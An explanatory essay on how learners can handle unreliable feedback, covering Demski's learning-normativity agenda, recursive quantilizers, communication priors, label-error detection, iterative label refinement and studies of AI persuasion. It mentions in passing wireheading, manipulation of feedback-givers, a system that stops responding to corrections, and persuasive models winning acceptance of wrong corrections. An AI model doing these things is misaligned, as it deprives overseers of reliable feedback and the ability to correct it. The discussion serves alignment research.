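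In *Learning Normativity*, Demski aims to let the learner work out what its feedback means as it goes along. He uses "normativity" to mean correct behaviour, in the loose sense of the word "should". He has three main requirements, each with two sub-requirements. His follow-up, *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* (2021), explains why he wants them together.

| Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|
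| **No perfect feedback.** Any piece of feedback may turn out to be wrong. | Teachers make mistakes and dictionaries contain misprints. |
| Uncertain feedback. People can say how sure they are. | Otherwise a hesitant verdict counts as much as a confident one. |
| Reinterpretable feedback. The learner can revise what feedback meant. | People cannot report their own biases if they are unaware of them. |
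| **No perfect loss function.** No formula for success is exactly right. | Hard optimisation exploits any gap between the formula and what people wanted. |
| Learning at all levels. The learner also learns how to learn. | The rule for learning the target is somebody's guess too. |
| Sharing between levels. Lessons at one level carry over to others. | People can give feedback on only a few levels. |
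| **Process-level feedback.** People can criticise how the learner reached an answer. | Bad reasoning can produce acceptable answers. |
| Whole-process feedback. No part of the learner is exempt. | A separate overseer would itself escape criticism. |
| Learned generalisation. Criticism of one line of reasoning counts against similar ones. | Nobody can check every line of reasoning by hand. |

### From certain labels to revisable ones

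The simplest way to use a label is to accept it as fact. If a learner gives a comment a 30% chance of being harmful, accepting the label "harmful" raises that to 100%. The learner can never lower it again, because under the rules of probability no finite amount of contrary evidence reduces a probability of 1.

In a Jeffrey update, the labeller supplies a new probability instead, such as "90% harmful". The learner adopts that number and adjusts its other beliefs to match. For any other claim A, such as "the writer will post more abuse", the new probability is

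P_new(A) = 0.9 × P(A | harmful) + 0.1 × P(A | harmless)

Virtual evidence is weaker again. The labeller states only the strength of the evidence, as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the label would be if the comment were harmful than if it were harmless. The learner multiplies its odds by this ratio. With a starting probability of 0.3 and a ratio of 9, the new odds are

(0.3 / 0.7) × 9 = 3.86

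which is a probability of 0.79.

| Learner's starting probability of "harmful" | Label accepted as fact | Jeffrey update to 0.9 | Virtual evidence with a ratio of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.99 |

The Jeffrey update discards whatever the learner already thought about the comment. If the learner was 99% sure a comment was harmful, being told "90% harmful" would make it less sure. Under a Jeffrey update, a second labeller who also says "90% harmful" changes nothing, whereas a second independent piece of virtual evidence would raise the learner's probability from 0.79 to 0.97. Demski objects that Jeffrey updates require the labeller's probabilities to be correct in themselves, which he expects to be a big problem in practice. Virtual evidence avoids this requirement, but someone still has to choose the correct strength for the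 evidence.

In the moderation example, a ratio of 9 is right for ordinary comments but not for sarcasm. Suppose a pretrained learner rightly gives a sarcastic comment only a 5% chance of being harmful. A four-to-one vote for "harmful" multiplies the odds of harm by 729, which leaves the learner 97% sure, wrongly, that the comment is harmful.

With either method, later evidence can still change the learner's conclusion about that comment, but not how the learner interprets the next label. Someone has decided which claim the labels bear on, and how strongly, before the learner sees any of them. Even overwhelming evidence that moderators misread sarcasm would therefore leave the next vote on a sarcastic comment with its full weight.

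### What reinterpretation would add

Demski wants the learner to treat the meaning of feedback as something to learn. In his examples, a learner might discover that a person's feedback is worse just before lunch. It might learn that "fruit" and "vegetable" are not useful categories, but keep the information in labels that used them. It might also learn that when people call something "weird" they usually mean unusual but sometimes mean bad, or that "I don't understand" is often a polite way to disagree.

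A small calculation shows how this could help with sarcasm. Suppose the learner considers three readings of the label "harmful", and has a starting probability for each:

| What the label reports | Starting probability | Share of "harmful" labels if the sarcasm is harmless | Share if the sarcasm is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, with 10% slips everywhere | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Whether the comment sounds hostile | 5% | 80% | 80% |
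| Harm, with 20% slips on sarcasm | 5% | 20% | 80% |

The learner also starts out 95% sure that sarcasm of this kind is harmless. Its confidence falls to 55% after one comment with a four-to-one vote for "harmful", but is back up to 90% after all 100 sarcastic comments, with 400 of 500 labels "harmful". If the labellers had been reporting harm and slipping 10% of the time, either 10% or 90% of the labels would have been "harmful". The "sounds hostile" reading fits the actual 80% over four billion times better than either. Under that reading, the labels carry no information about whether sarcasm does harm, so the learner mostly returns to its original opinion. If it had treated the same 500 labels as virtual evidence, it would have become almost certain of the wrong answer.

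Reinterpreting the labels can protect what a learner already knows, but the learner could not have learned from them that sarcasm is harmless, because the third reading fits the labels equally well if sarcasm is harmful. A learner with no initial opinion about sarcasm would end up only 33% sure that it is harmless. In a community where the labels are the same but the sarcasm really does harm, a learner that started out 95% sure it was harmless would explain away labels that were mostly right.

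The calculation was also easy because someone had already listed the three readings. Demski wants the learner to find such readings itself. He recognises that this seems to leave the learner without a fixed loss function, since revising what a label means can also change the penalty for disagreeing with it.

### The regress

Developers usually treat a loss function as exact. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* describes this as a misunderstanding, because people mean that good outcomes lie roughly in some direction, while the formula they write specifies one precise target.

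The obvious alternative is to have the learner infer the target, but then someone has to specify how to infer it. A bad specification could lead a system to take control of its own reward signal, which researchers call wireheading, or to manipulate the people who give the feedback. Mindermann and Armstrong's result adds that behaviour alone does not reveal what people want. Armstrong's answer is to give the learner the right prior information. Demski replies that the learner would have to learn this prior from people too, and someone would have to specify how. Each step gains something but leaves a new specification problem. For the moderators, the levels might begin like this:

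1. Which comments are harmful?
2. How should a learner infer harm from the labels?
3. How should it choose between methods of inference?

People cannot give feedback on every question in an endless series, so Demski proposes a single learner for all the levels. What it learns at one level would then help at the others. For instance, a preference for simple explanations is useful for judging both comments and ways to interpret labels.

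Some mistakes need feedback on the reasoning itself. The human simulator predicts labels at least as well as the direct translator does, so more labels will never provide evidence against it. Someone who could see how it worked could object directly to judging comments by what raters would say. Demski claims that wireheading and manipulation likewise need process-level feedback, because a learner that equates human values with whatever feedback people give will predict that feedback accurately, even when it has manipulated them into giving it. When a reader asked whether the claim was an established result, he said he had looked for a citation and not found one.

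For this to be practical, an objection must also count against similar reasoning, but the usual rules of probability make similar hypotheses more likely. Suppose a learner has ten variants of the human simulator, each with a probability of 5%. If a person rules one out, its 5% is divided among all the remaining hypotheses in proportion to their probabilities, so each of the other nine variants rises to about 5.3%. Demski makes this point about Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of learning that considers every possible computer program.

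A second system could learn from examples to recognise bad hypotheses, but its own hypotheses could be just as bad, and nobody would be giving feedback on them. The alternative is to let hypotheses evaluate one another. The weight of a hypothesis can then depend partly on its evaluation of itself, and each new observation changes the weights of the hypotheses doing the evaluating as well as those being evaluated. It is unclear how such a learner should update. One reader thought a few people working part-time could probably solve this in a few years. Demski did not claim it would take longer, but pointed out that easy answers to the separate requirements may not work together.

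All of this also assumes that people can read a model's reasoning well enough to criticise it, which Demski says is unrealistic without powerful tools for the purpose.

### Recursive quantilizers

To show that the requirements are not simply impossible, Demski sketches a design based on quantilizers. A quantilizer is a procedure that optimises only mildly, because its measure of value may be wrong. It has three inputs:

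- a value function V, which scores possible outputs
- a safe distribution S over outputs, from which a random draw is very unlikely to be catastrophic
- a fraction p, which sets how hard to optimise

The quantilizer ranks the outputs in S by their scores and picks one at random from the top fraction p. Suppose one output in a million from S is catastrophic and p is 1%. The chance of catastrophe is then at most one in 10,000, even if V wrongly gives catastrophes the highest scores.

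Someone still has to choose V, S and p, and Demski wants the system to learn them too. He therefore has the quantilizer select a tuple that contains everything at once:

(o, V, S, p)

Here o is the output the user wants, such as a moderation classifier. Each step takes three tuples, uses V from one, S from another and p from the last, and produces a new tuple. The three inputs come from earlier steps, each with three inputs of its own, so the process forms a tree.

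Demski looks for the point where further levels make no difference. A distribution D over tuples is stationary if drawing three tuples from D and running a step on them gives a result that also has distribution D. The user then draws a tuple from D and takes its output o.

Many distributions can be stationary, including useless and dangerous ones, and the one the process reaches depends on where it starts. The learner therefore assigns probabilities to possible starting distributions. When a person objects to a tuple, the learner lowers the probability of every starting distribution that leads to it. The person might object to a classifier, a way of scoring classifiers, or a way of judging scoring methods. Each update takes a lot of computation, because the learner has to run a very large tree many times to find which tuples a starting distribution produces.

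Demski identifies two failures in his own design. The more serious one is that feedback still can't be reinterpreted. A fixed rule translates each piece of feedback into a change in the probabilities of tuples. If the system learns a better way to interpret moderation labels, it will still process new labels in the old way.

The other failure of feedback, this time on the whole process, could occur if the starting distribution consisted mostly of malicious tuples that select innocent-looking but dangerous successors. They would disappear from later steps, so feedback on the final distribution would never reach them. People could remove particular malicious tuples from the starting distribution, but this would not generalise to similar ones, because no earlier step selected them. The only solution Demski sees is to assign probabilities to stationary distributions directly, but he doesn't know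 how to do this without first running the possibly malicious code to find them.

*Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020) tries to fix both failures. The process now selects whole question-answering systems. People supply the first value function and the first safe distribution. At each later stage, one system supplies a value function and another supplies a safe distribution, and a quantilizer uses these to select the next systems. The first value function takes human feedback literally, so feedback always has some effect. Later ones can use context and people's comments to interpret it less literally.

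In practice, developers would have to train an efficient model to imitate each stage before moving to the next, and add feedback along the way. Demski warns that a partly trained system could become so sure people were mistaken that it stopped responding to their corrections.

Demski also came to doubt that quantilizers were the right starting point. Their safety guarantee weakens with repetition. If each stage keeps the best tenth, the limit on the risk of catastrophe can grow tenfold each time, and a limit of one in a million is worthless after six stages. Better value functions might reduce the risk at each stage enough to compensate, but he has no argument that they would. A single badly chosen value function could also lead to worse choices at every later stage.

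### Feedback as communication

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, responded to Demski's agenda by proposing a learner that starts instead from the assumption that someone is trying to tell it something. It would then infer why that person chose this message over the alternatives. *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy* (2020) explains the idea with a game. Alice has a red triangle, a blue square or a red circle, and Bob has to guess which. She can send only one of three messages: "My object is round", "My object is red" or "This is not a pipe".

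Taken literally, "red" leaves Bob undecided between the triangle and the circle. But if Alice had the circle, she could have said "round" and removed all doubt. So "red" must mean the triangle, which leaves "not a pipe" for the square.

In the formal version, P₀(X | "M") is Bob's guess at the object X from the literal content of the message M. Each later guess also assumes that Alice chose her message with the previous guess in mind:

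P_{k+1}(X | "M") ∝ P("M" maximises P_k(X | "M") | X) × P₀(X | "M")

| Message | Literal guess | After one revision |
|---|---|---|
| "My object is round" | Circle | Circle |
| "My object is red" | Triangle 50%, circle 50% | Triangle |
| "This is not a pipe" | One third each | Square |

More revisions change nothing, so Bob has reached a fixed point. In general, many codes can be fixed points, provided both players know which one they are using. The literal guess determines which fixed point the revisions reach.

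People don't choose their words as carefully as this ideal Alice, so a practical version would replace "maximises" with a rough model of how people decide what to say. The learner could also treat that model, and even its own source code, as messages that might contain mistakes. If the model and code start close enough to what the developers intended, reinterpreting them should bring them closer. Wentworth calls the set of good enough starting points a basin of convergence. He acknowledges that the idea solves almost none of the core problems of alignment, because it still needs a good enough model of people and a way to refer to their values. If every assumption is open to revision, the learner also has no fixed assumption to rely on when its starting point is too far off.

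For moderation labels, this approach would be most useful when moderators can't express what they mean with the labels available. If the only buttons are "harmful" and "harmless", some moderators may press "harmful" to get rid of spam, and a learner that accounts for the limited options could infer this. It would help less with sarcasm, where moderators say what they mean but misread the comment.

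Demski agreed that his own design lacked any notion of people trying to communicate, but he objected to starting from a built-in model of communication because the system would have trouble outgrowing it. He said he would rather teach the system such a model as part of a broader education. Wentworth largely accepted the criticism. His approach depends on the system moving beyond its initial model, and he said there was essentially no theory to show that it would.

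A later proposal relies instead on what speakers say about their meaning. The learner considers several interpretations of everything a person has said, including any remarks about how to interpret the rest. It assigns more probability to interpretations under which those remarks are true, then scores the interpretations again using the new probabilities.

For example, suppose a speaker of an unknown language makes two statements. One interpretation is "It's cold" and "I always describe the weather correctly". The other is "It's raining" and "I describe the weather correctly 60% of the time". The learner starts out considering the two interpretations equally likely, and independently thinks there is a 10% chance that it is cold and a 30% chance that it is raining. The probability of the rain interpretation rises to 63% after one round and 72% after two, and keeps rising towards 100%. It rises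 because rain is more likely than cold and because the claim to be right 60% of the time is easier to satisfy.

The correct meaning should be a fixed point of this process, in that no slight reinterpretation would make the speaker's explanations fit better. A learner that starts close enough should therefore reach it. But people can only explain the mistakes they know about. If moderators say they often can't tell when someone is joking, the learner can discount their labels on sarcasm. If they mistakenly believe they always can, and say so, the same process will make the learner trust those labels more.

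### Feedback on hidden beliefs

Demski returned to the problem in a later post in his series *Pointing at Normativity*, where he contrasts partial feedback with complete feedback. With partial feedback, people can correct only some of a system's claims, and the system uses other, hidden claims to predict those. Ordinary labels are partial feedback because they correct a classifier's outputs on comments but not any internal assumption about what "harmful" refers to. With complete feedback, the trainer can change any part of the system.

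He describes this using logical induction, a theory of reasoning in which imaginary traders bet on claims and the market prices serve as probabilities. A trainer could add any trader to the market, including one whose bets cancel out those of an existing trader.

Demski argues that complete feedback is necessary for safety, because partial feedback always leaves some bad hypotheses, such as the human simulator, that it cannot rule out. Complete feedback isn't sufficient, because people still have to recognise the bad hypotheses. The system also has to learn which feedback is legitimate, so that it gives no weight to approval obtained through manipulation. He leaves open how to prevent such manipulation without giving the system a reason to ignore honest corrections that it wrongly considers illegitimate. He also hasn't worked out what mathematical guarantees such a learner could have.

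One reader objected that continual training towards accurate predictions may work around a person's change to one of a system's beliefs if that change makes its predictions worse. For example, if a developer forced a moderation classifier to judge harm directly but kept training it on the same labels, the penalty for failing to predict the labellers' "harmful" votes on sarcasm would push it back towards predicting those votes.

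### How much of this a learner needs

Rohin Shah, who reviewed Demski's agenda for the *Alignment Newsletter*, doubted that people could give good feedback at high levels. He argued that people thinking about general methods often miss considerations that would be obvious in a concrete case. A moderator may see at once that a comment is a joke but give poor advice about how a learner should weigh evidence of humour.

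Demski accepted that this was a significant barrier. He replied that the system needs to be able to use feedback at every level, but doesn't need to receive it at every level. If people get confused at the sixth level because they can't keep so many levels in mind, the system should work out what they would have said with better memories. To do this, the system must already have learned to distinguish their considered views from their confusion.

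Shah also worried that the earliest feedback would determine how the system interpreted everything afterwards, so an early mistake could become permanent. Demski's ideal solution is to restart training whenever new feedback arrives, so that all of it counts from the beginning, though he concedes that this is not feasible.

Shah's broader objection was that a method of interpreting feedback only has to be good enough. He gave the example of Boltzmann rationality, a common model of human choice in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes choose a worse one:

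P(choice) ∝ exp(β × value of the choice)

The number β sets how reliably people choose well. Shah suspects that this model works mainly because it treats feedback as uncertain. Demski answered that it always treats the most common choice as the best one, so it fails wherever mistakes are more common than correct choices. Sarcasm in the moderation example is such a case. Because 80% of the labels are "harmful", the model rates "harmful" as the better label whatever positive value β takes.

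Shah agreed, and said that developers should improve the model as systems become more capable. He doubted that anyone would find a method that works at every level of capability, and preferred to notice and fix failures as they arise. He also pointed out that a simple training method can produce a system that interprets people with more sophistication than the method itself does. Fixing failures as they arise is sensible when they are visible, but a developer without an answer key may never learn that the interpretation of the labels needs fixing.

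In his review of the agenda, Jérémy questioned whether any of Demski's suggestions would end the regress. Learning what people really mean by their feedback restates the problem, because no feedback about their meaning is fully reliable either. Combining all the levels in one learner leaves open who corrects the way it applies its general rules, and it works only if the levels together contain a finite amount of useful information. A learner that accepts criticism of itself can stop the regress, but its conclusions depend heavily on its initial assumptions, so two such learners might examine themselves equally carefully and still disagree about what is right. Jérémy doesn't consider this fatal to a research agenda, whose purpose is to describe open problems.

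The objection is strongest for moral questions, where there may be no independent fact to show which learner went wrong. Some philosophers have described ways to reach decisions without assuming a single right answer. In *The Pursuit of Happiness*, Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms argue that nothing settles how to compare one person's happiness with another's, so an agreement between two people is a convention that could have been different. Richard Pettigrew proposes that people whose values change should combine the values of their past, present and future selves, giving more weight to the selves they are more closely connected to. Neither approach ensures that the result improves on its inputs. Two people might agree to rob a bank, and someone's future values might be worse than their present ones. Recursive quantilizers are at least designed to improve at each stage, but the system's own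 value functions determine what counts as an improvement.

### What exists in working form

Recursive quantilizers are a mathematical sketch, and nobody has shown that they can train a classifier. Wentworth's communication prior, the proposal based on speakers' explanations, and Demski's complete feedback are also theoretical, supported at most by small worked examples.

Some of the components are more developed. Training on uncertain labels is routine, and Raykar and colleagues' method does it. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient algorithm for ordinary, non-recursive quantilizers in settings with a finite number of states and actions. A reader of Wentworth's post noted that related techniques are common at the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

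A developer could also use standard statistical software to build the calculation with three readings of the label "harmful", if someone supplies the readings and their starting probabilities.

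## Sending disagreements back to people

When a model disagrees with a label, a developer can have a person compare the two answers and pick one, then train the model on the revised labels. This doesn't require a theory of what labels mean. The confidence loss lets a student keep its own answer automatically, whereas here a person has to agree to the change. The approach therefore depends on people recognising a better answer even if they didn't think of it themselves.

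### Finding labels worth a second look

People cannot recheck a million labels, so they need a way to find the suspicious ones. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, proposed a method that works with any classifier that outputs probabilities:

1. Train the classifier on part of the data and use it to predict the labels of the rest. Repeat with different parts until every item has a prediction from a classifier that never saw its label.
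2. Set a threshold for each category. This is the average probability that the classifier gives to the category among the items that carry that label.
3. For each item, find the categories whose thresholds it reaches, and take the one with the highest probability. If this is not the item's label, flag the label as a probable error.

Separate thresholds stop the classifier from flagging too many items just because it is overconfident about one category.

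Suppose each comment in the moderation example has one label, and the classifier has learned exactly how often people call each kind of comment harmful. The thresholds are then 0.82 for "harmful" and 0.79 for "harmless".

| Comment and label | Number | Probability of the other label | Threshold | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmful comment labelled "harmless" | 45 | 0.90 | 0.82 | Yes |
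| Ordinary harmless comment labelled "harmful" | 45 | 0.90 | 0.79 | Yes |
| Harmless sarcasm labelled "harmful" | 80 | 0.20 | 0.79 | No |
| Harmless sarcasm labelled "harmless" | 20 | 0.80 | 0.82 | No |

The method finds all 90 independent errors and none of the 80 shared ones. It also comes close to flagging the 20 correct labels on sarcastic items. If 85% of people misread sarcasm instead of 80%, it would flag every correct label on those items and still miss all the wrong ones. Like Tanno and colleagues, Northcutt and colleagues assume that errors depend only on an item's true category, which is false for sarcasm.

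Northcutt and a later team used the method to look for mistakes in the test sets of ten well-known datasets, and had people check the labels it flagged. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), they estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across the ten test sets. Correcting or removing these labels did not change how models ranked on the benchmarks. The estimate likely leaves out some mistakes, including those that a classifier learns to share with the labellers.

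### Iterative label refinement

A label can also be a whole written answer. Language models usually learn a task by imitating example answers, called demonstrations. People then compare pairs of the model's own answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, asked what happens when both the demonstrations and the comparisons are unreliable. They proposed using the comparisons to edit the demonstrations:

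1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and train a model on each.
2. Have each model answer the questions in the half it didn't train on. On its own half, it would tend to repeat the mistakes it had learned.
3. Show the supervisor the existing answer and the model's answer to each question, and ask which is better.
4. Where the supervisor prefers the model's answer, replace the demonstration. Change at most 15% of the demonstrations in a round, starting with the choices the supervisor is surest about.
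5. Train a new model on the revised demonstrations, starting from the original pretrained model, and repeat.

In most of the experiments, a small language model acted as the supervisor. It wrote the demonstrations, and a classifier built on the same model made the comparisons. The tasks were school maths problems (GSM8K), database queries (BIRD), and a mixture of ordinary instructions and unsafe requests that the model should refuse (SaferPaca). The supervisors had 2 or 7 billion parameters, and the students had 7 or 70 billion.

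Ye and colleagues compared their method with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train on comparisons. DPO adjusts the model directly so that it becomes more likely to give the preferred answer. In all four combinations of task and model, label refinement did better, while DPO improved little on the demonstrations alone or made the student worse. Ye and colleagues give exact figures for a 7-billion-parameter student learning maths from a 2-billion-parameter supervisor:

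| Accuracy on GSM8K | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| DPO, comparing the model's answers with the demonstrations | 36.3% | 36.2% | 35.4% | 34.8% |
| DPO with a loss designed for noisy comparisons (cDPO) | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
| Label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

The gains are only a few percentage points. The version of DPO in the second row learned from the same kind of comparison as label refinement and still got worse over time, so most of the difference seems to come from how the method uses the comparisons. The comparisons also matter. When Ye and colleagues replaced demonstrations with the model's answers without asking the supervisor, performance fell on every task.

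They then repeated the experiment with people. Online workers spent one to two minutes writing an answer to each of 1,000 instructions, and other workers had up to a minute to choose between two answers. Over two rounds, label refinement improved a 70-billion-parameter student quickly and steadily, while DPO either improved it slowly or stopped helping early. In one case, a worker had explained "random forest", a machine-learning method, as an unmapped forest in nature, and a reviewer chose the model's correct explanation instead.

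GPT-4o scored the answers in this study, so the improvement reflects another model's preferences. Ye and colleagues also acknowledge that mistakes made under time pressure may differ from those made because a task is too hard. The next worker can easily notice a hurried worker's slip, and the study's results with people resembled its results when the comparisons were reliable.

### Why changing the data can work

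DPO penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, and a number β sets the strength of the penalty. If there are two possible answers and plenty of comparisons, its ideal solution is

new odds of A = old odds of A × (share who prefer A / share who prefer B)^(1/β)

Suppose the student gives the right answer to one question 20% of the time, and the supervisor prefers the right answer in 90% of comparisons. On another question, the student is right 80% of the time, but the supervisor prefers the wrong answer in 60% of comparisons.

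| β | Right on the first question, from 20% | Right on the second question, from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34% | 78% |
| 0.3 | 99.7% | 51% |
| 0.03 | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |

A strong penalty prevents the student from correcting its mistake on the first question, but a weak one lets a slight bias in the comparisons become near-certainty on the second. Ye and colleagues found the same conflict in experiments with DPO, which worked best with a weak penalty when the comparisons were perfect. When the comparisons were unreliable, DPO helped only within a narrow range of strong penalties, and those penalties also kept the student from unlearning what it had copied from bad demonstrations.

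In label refinement, a bad comparison puts one bad answer into the data, and good answers to similar questions can outweigh it. Each new model also starts from the pretrained model, so it can differ greatly from the previous model without inheriting that model's mistakes.

Ye and colleagues write that the data will improve as long as the supervisor picks the better answer more than half the time. This needs a further condition. Take the cases where exactly one of the two answers is right. If the model is right in R of them, the existing answer is right in W, and the supervisor chooses correctly with probability c, the number of right answers changes by

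c × R − (1 − c) × W

When R and W are equal, any c above 50% is enough. If the model is right in only a quarter of the disagreements, c has to be above 75%. Such a low share becomes more likely as the data improve, because fewer labelling mistakes remain for the model to fix.

The supervisor also has to be reliable on the kind of item being disputed. In the moderation example, a label-matching model would propose changing 110 of 1,000 single labels. Ninety of these are mistakes on ordinary comments, and 20 are correct labels on sarcastic ones. Another moderator with the usual error rates would accept about 81 of the good changes and 16 of the bad ones. Accuracy would rise from 83% to 89.5%, but the number of sarcastic comments with the right label would fall from 20 to four.

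A pretrained model that understood sarcasm would instead propose "harmless" for the 80 mislabelled comments, and the moderator would accept about 16. Choosing between "harmful" and "harmless" is the same task as labelling the comment in the first place, whereas choosing between two essays can be much easier than writing one. To do better, she would need to see something she missed the first time, such as an explanation of the joke.

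### Reviewers who cannot tell

A second look doesn't reveal every mistake. *AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta in which a language model judges code changes. To improve the model's instructions, the researchers use the outcomes of earlier changes as labels, such as whether engineers merged or abandoned a change. These labels can mislead because engineers also abandon good changes, for example when two people have solved the same problem.

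A second model, called the teacher, therefore reviews each label. It reads everything the judge will see, plus the outcome. It can then keep the label and explain it, correct it, or abstain, which removes the item from the training data. Its instructions favour abstaining over a doubtful correction, and it corrected only 2 of 512 labels. It abstained on 60% of the changes that engineers abandoned after review, but on only 5.5% of those they merged.

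To test the teacher, Shahidi and colleagues reversed a quarter of the labels on 185 code changes. The teacher set aside 13 of the 24 merged changes that they had mislabelled as abandoned, along with 16 of the 73 that engineers had actually abandoned. It kept 19 of the 22 abandoned changes that they had mislabelled as merged. The share of wrong labels fell from 24.9% to 20.4%. Abstaining therefore removed some wrong labels, but seldom those on bad changes that looked good to a reader. The confident misreading of sarcasm might pass in the same way, since a teacher that also misread the joke could easily explain why the comment was harmful.

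Shahidi and colleagues also asked two teams of engineers to judge 56 attempts at coding tasks without knowing whether they had passed hidden tests. The engineers spent about five minutes on each attempt. Of the 36 attempts that had failed, one team called 3 incorrect and the other called 4. The engineers rated failed attempts correct more than half the time, and about a third of the time they said it was impossible to tell.

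This is strong evidence that competent people can miss a fault with the answer in front of them. However, the engineers saw only one attempt at a time, and having a better answer for comparison may help. In the same project, a model judge that could compare each attempt with the code engineers had used reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.60 with the tests, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Without that code, the same procedure reached 0.35, though on a different set of tasks. But the judge knew which of the two was the reference, while a reviewer deciding whether the label or the model is right doesn't know which answer to treat as the reference.

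### Revising principles along with judgements

No hidden test can settle a moral question, so a proposed correction needs some other support. Philosophers have a procedure for this called reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls described in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, explains the version that Norman Daniels developed:

1. Collect moral judgements about particular cases, and discard those that people made in haste, under pressure or out of self-interest.
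2. Propose principles that would explain the remaining judgements.
3. Check both against background theories that have independent support, such as findings in psychology about how the wording of a case affects people's answers.
4. Where they conflict, revise whichever has the weaker support, and continue until everything fits.

Any principle or judgement can be revised. For example, the principle that the majority should always get its way conflicts with the judgement that everyone has a right to freedom of conscience. Rawls kept the judgement and revised the principle. In other cases, a well-supported principle might show that a judgement was mistaken.

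A moderation team could use the procedure to check its labels for sarcastic comments. Suppose the moderators accept the principle that a comment is harmful if it attacks someone, and the model flags a joke that they labelled harmful although it attacks nobody. They might change the label, or they might decide that the principle was incomplete and that a comment is harmful if many readers will take it as an attack. They could not get this choice from a model trained only to match their labels.

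Brophy argues that language model training already resembles this procedure, but in one direction only. In constitutional AI, Anthropic's method, a model criticises and revises its answers using a written list of principles. The principles change the answers, but hard cases do not change the principles. He proposes revising the principles in response to hard cases too. This is reasonable, since people are unlikely to get the principles right at the first attempt, and a surprising verdict is a good reason to look at them again.

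The standard objection to reflective equilibrium is that it may only make people's prejudices consistent. Defenders reply that background theories provide an outside check. For instance, evidence that readers often miss a joke in writing would count against the moderators' first impressions. Another objection is that different people may reach different equilibria, as in the two responses to the sarcastic joke, which each make the labels and the principle consistent. Brophy replies that people can compare equilibria as scientists compare theories, by how much they explain and how well they fit the evidence. That would rule out some equilibria, but it could leave both definitions of harm in place.

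### Asking which value is wiser

The moral graph applies a similar idea to many people at once. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, wanted to keep people's moral learning, which an average or a majority vote would lose. Their process has four steps:

1. A chatbot asks each participant how an AI model should answer a difficult question. If the participant replies with a slogan, the chatbot asks about real choices they have made and what they paid attention to.
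2. It turns the answers into a "values card", a short list of the things that person attends to. Two people who both value honesty may get different cards. One attends to the limits of her evidence, and the other to how someone might misunderstand his words.
3. Another model writes stories about imaginary people who move from one value to another. Participants say whether the person in the story became wiser.
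4. If a majority say yes, the graph gains an arrow from the first value to the second, for that context.

Here, a new value is "wiser" than an old one if somebody who has learned to choose by the new value no longer needs the old one, perhaps because it clarifies what really mattered or balances the old value with other concerns. For example, a moderator might move from "remove anything that sounds cruel" to "find out who the comment is aimed at", and feel that the second covers what she cared about in the first.

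Klingefjord and colleagues rank the values with PageRank, an algorithm developed to rank web pages. It gives a value more credit for being judged wiser than a well-supported value. If people think A is wiser than B, and D is wiser than A, the comparison between A and B also raises D's score.

In a trial, 500 Americans went through the process with three questions, one of them from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle where the arrows led back to their starting point. Most participants (89%) thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. On the abortion question, the most common value among people who had considered an abortion themselves was "informed autonomy". As more people took part, it rose to the top of the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes.

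This result is the most relevant to correcting a majority, because the process moved a minority's view up without anyone choosing the experts in advance. However, it concerns only one value on one question, and having faced a decision is only a rough sign that someone knows better.

The arrows also depend on how well the model tells its stories. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, so participants were given a case only for the new value. Klingefjord and colleagues say more work is needed on how far a convincing story can sway people. A useful test would be to write an equally good story for the opposite change and see whether people accept that too.

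### When acceptance reflects persuasion

There is now good evidence that language models can sway people in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people took part in almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a model or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

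| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with a neutral chat | Models' lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while human debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

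The results on accuracy matter more for anyone using people to check a model's corrections. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. People could hardly tell accurate claims from false ones, since the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly they felt their partner had made things up.

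These were opinions about policy, so the study does not show how often a model can persuade people to accept a wrong label. It does show that a high acceptance rate is poor evidence that a correction is right. As with virtual evidence, the strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely reviewers are to accept a right correction than a wrong one.

If reviewers accept 90% of right corrections and 30% of wrong ones, acceptance triples the odds that a correction is right. If a more persuasive model raises those rates to 95% and 90%, reviewers accept more of its corrections, but acceptance multiplies the odds by only about 1.06.

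Suppose the model in the moderation example explains why each sarcastic comment is harmless, and this convinces 90% of reviewers. They would correct 72 of the 80 wrong labels. In a community with the same labels but where the sarcasm is harmful, the same explanations could lead reviewers to make 72 of 80 correct labels wrong. The developer would see the same acceptance rate in both communities.

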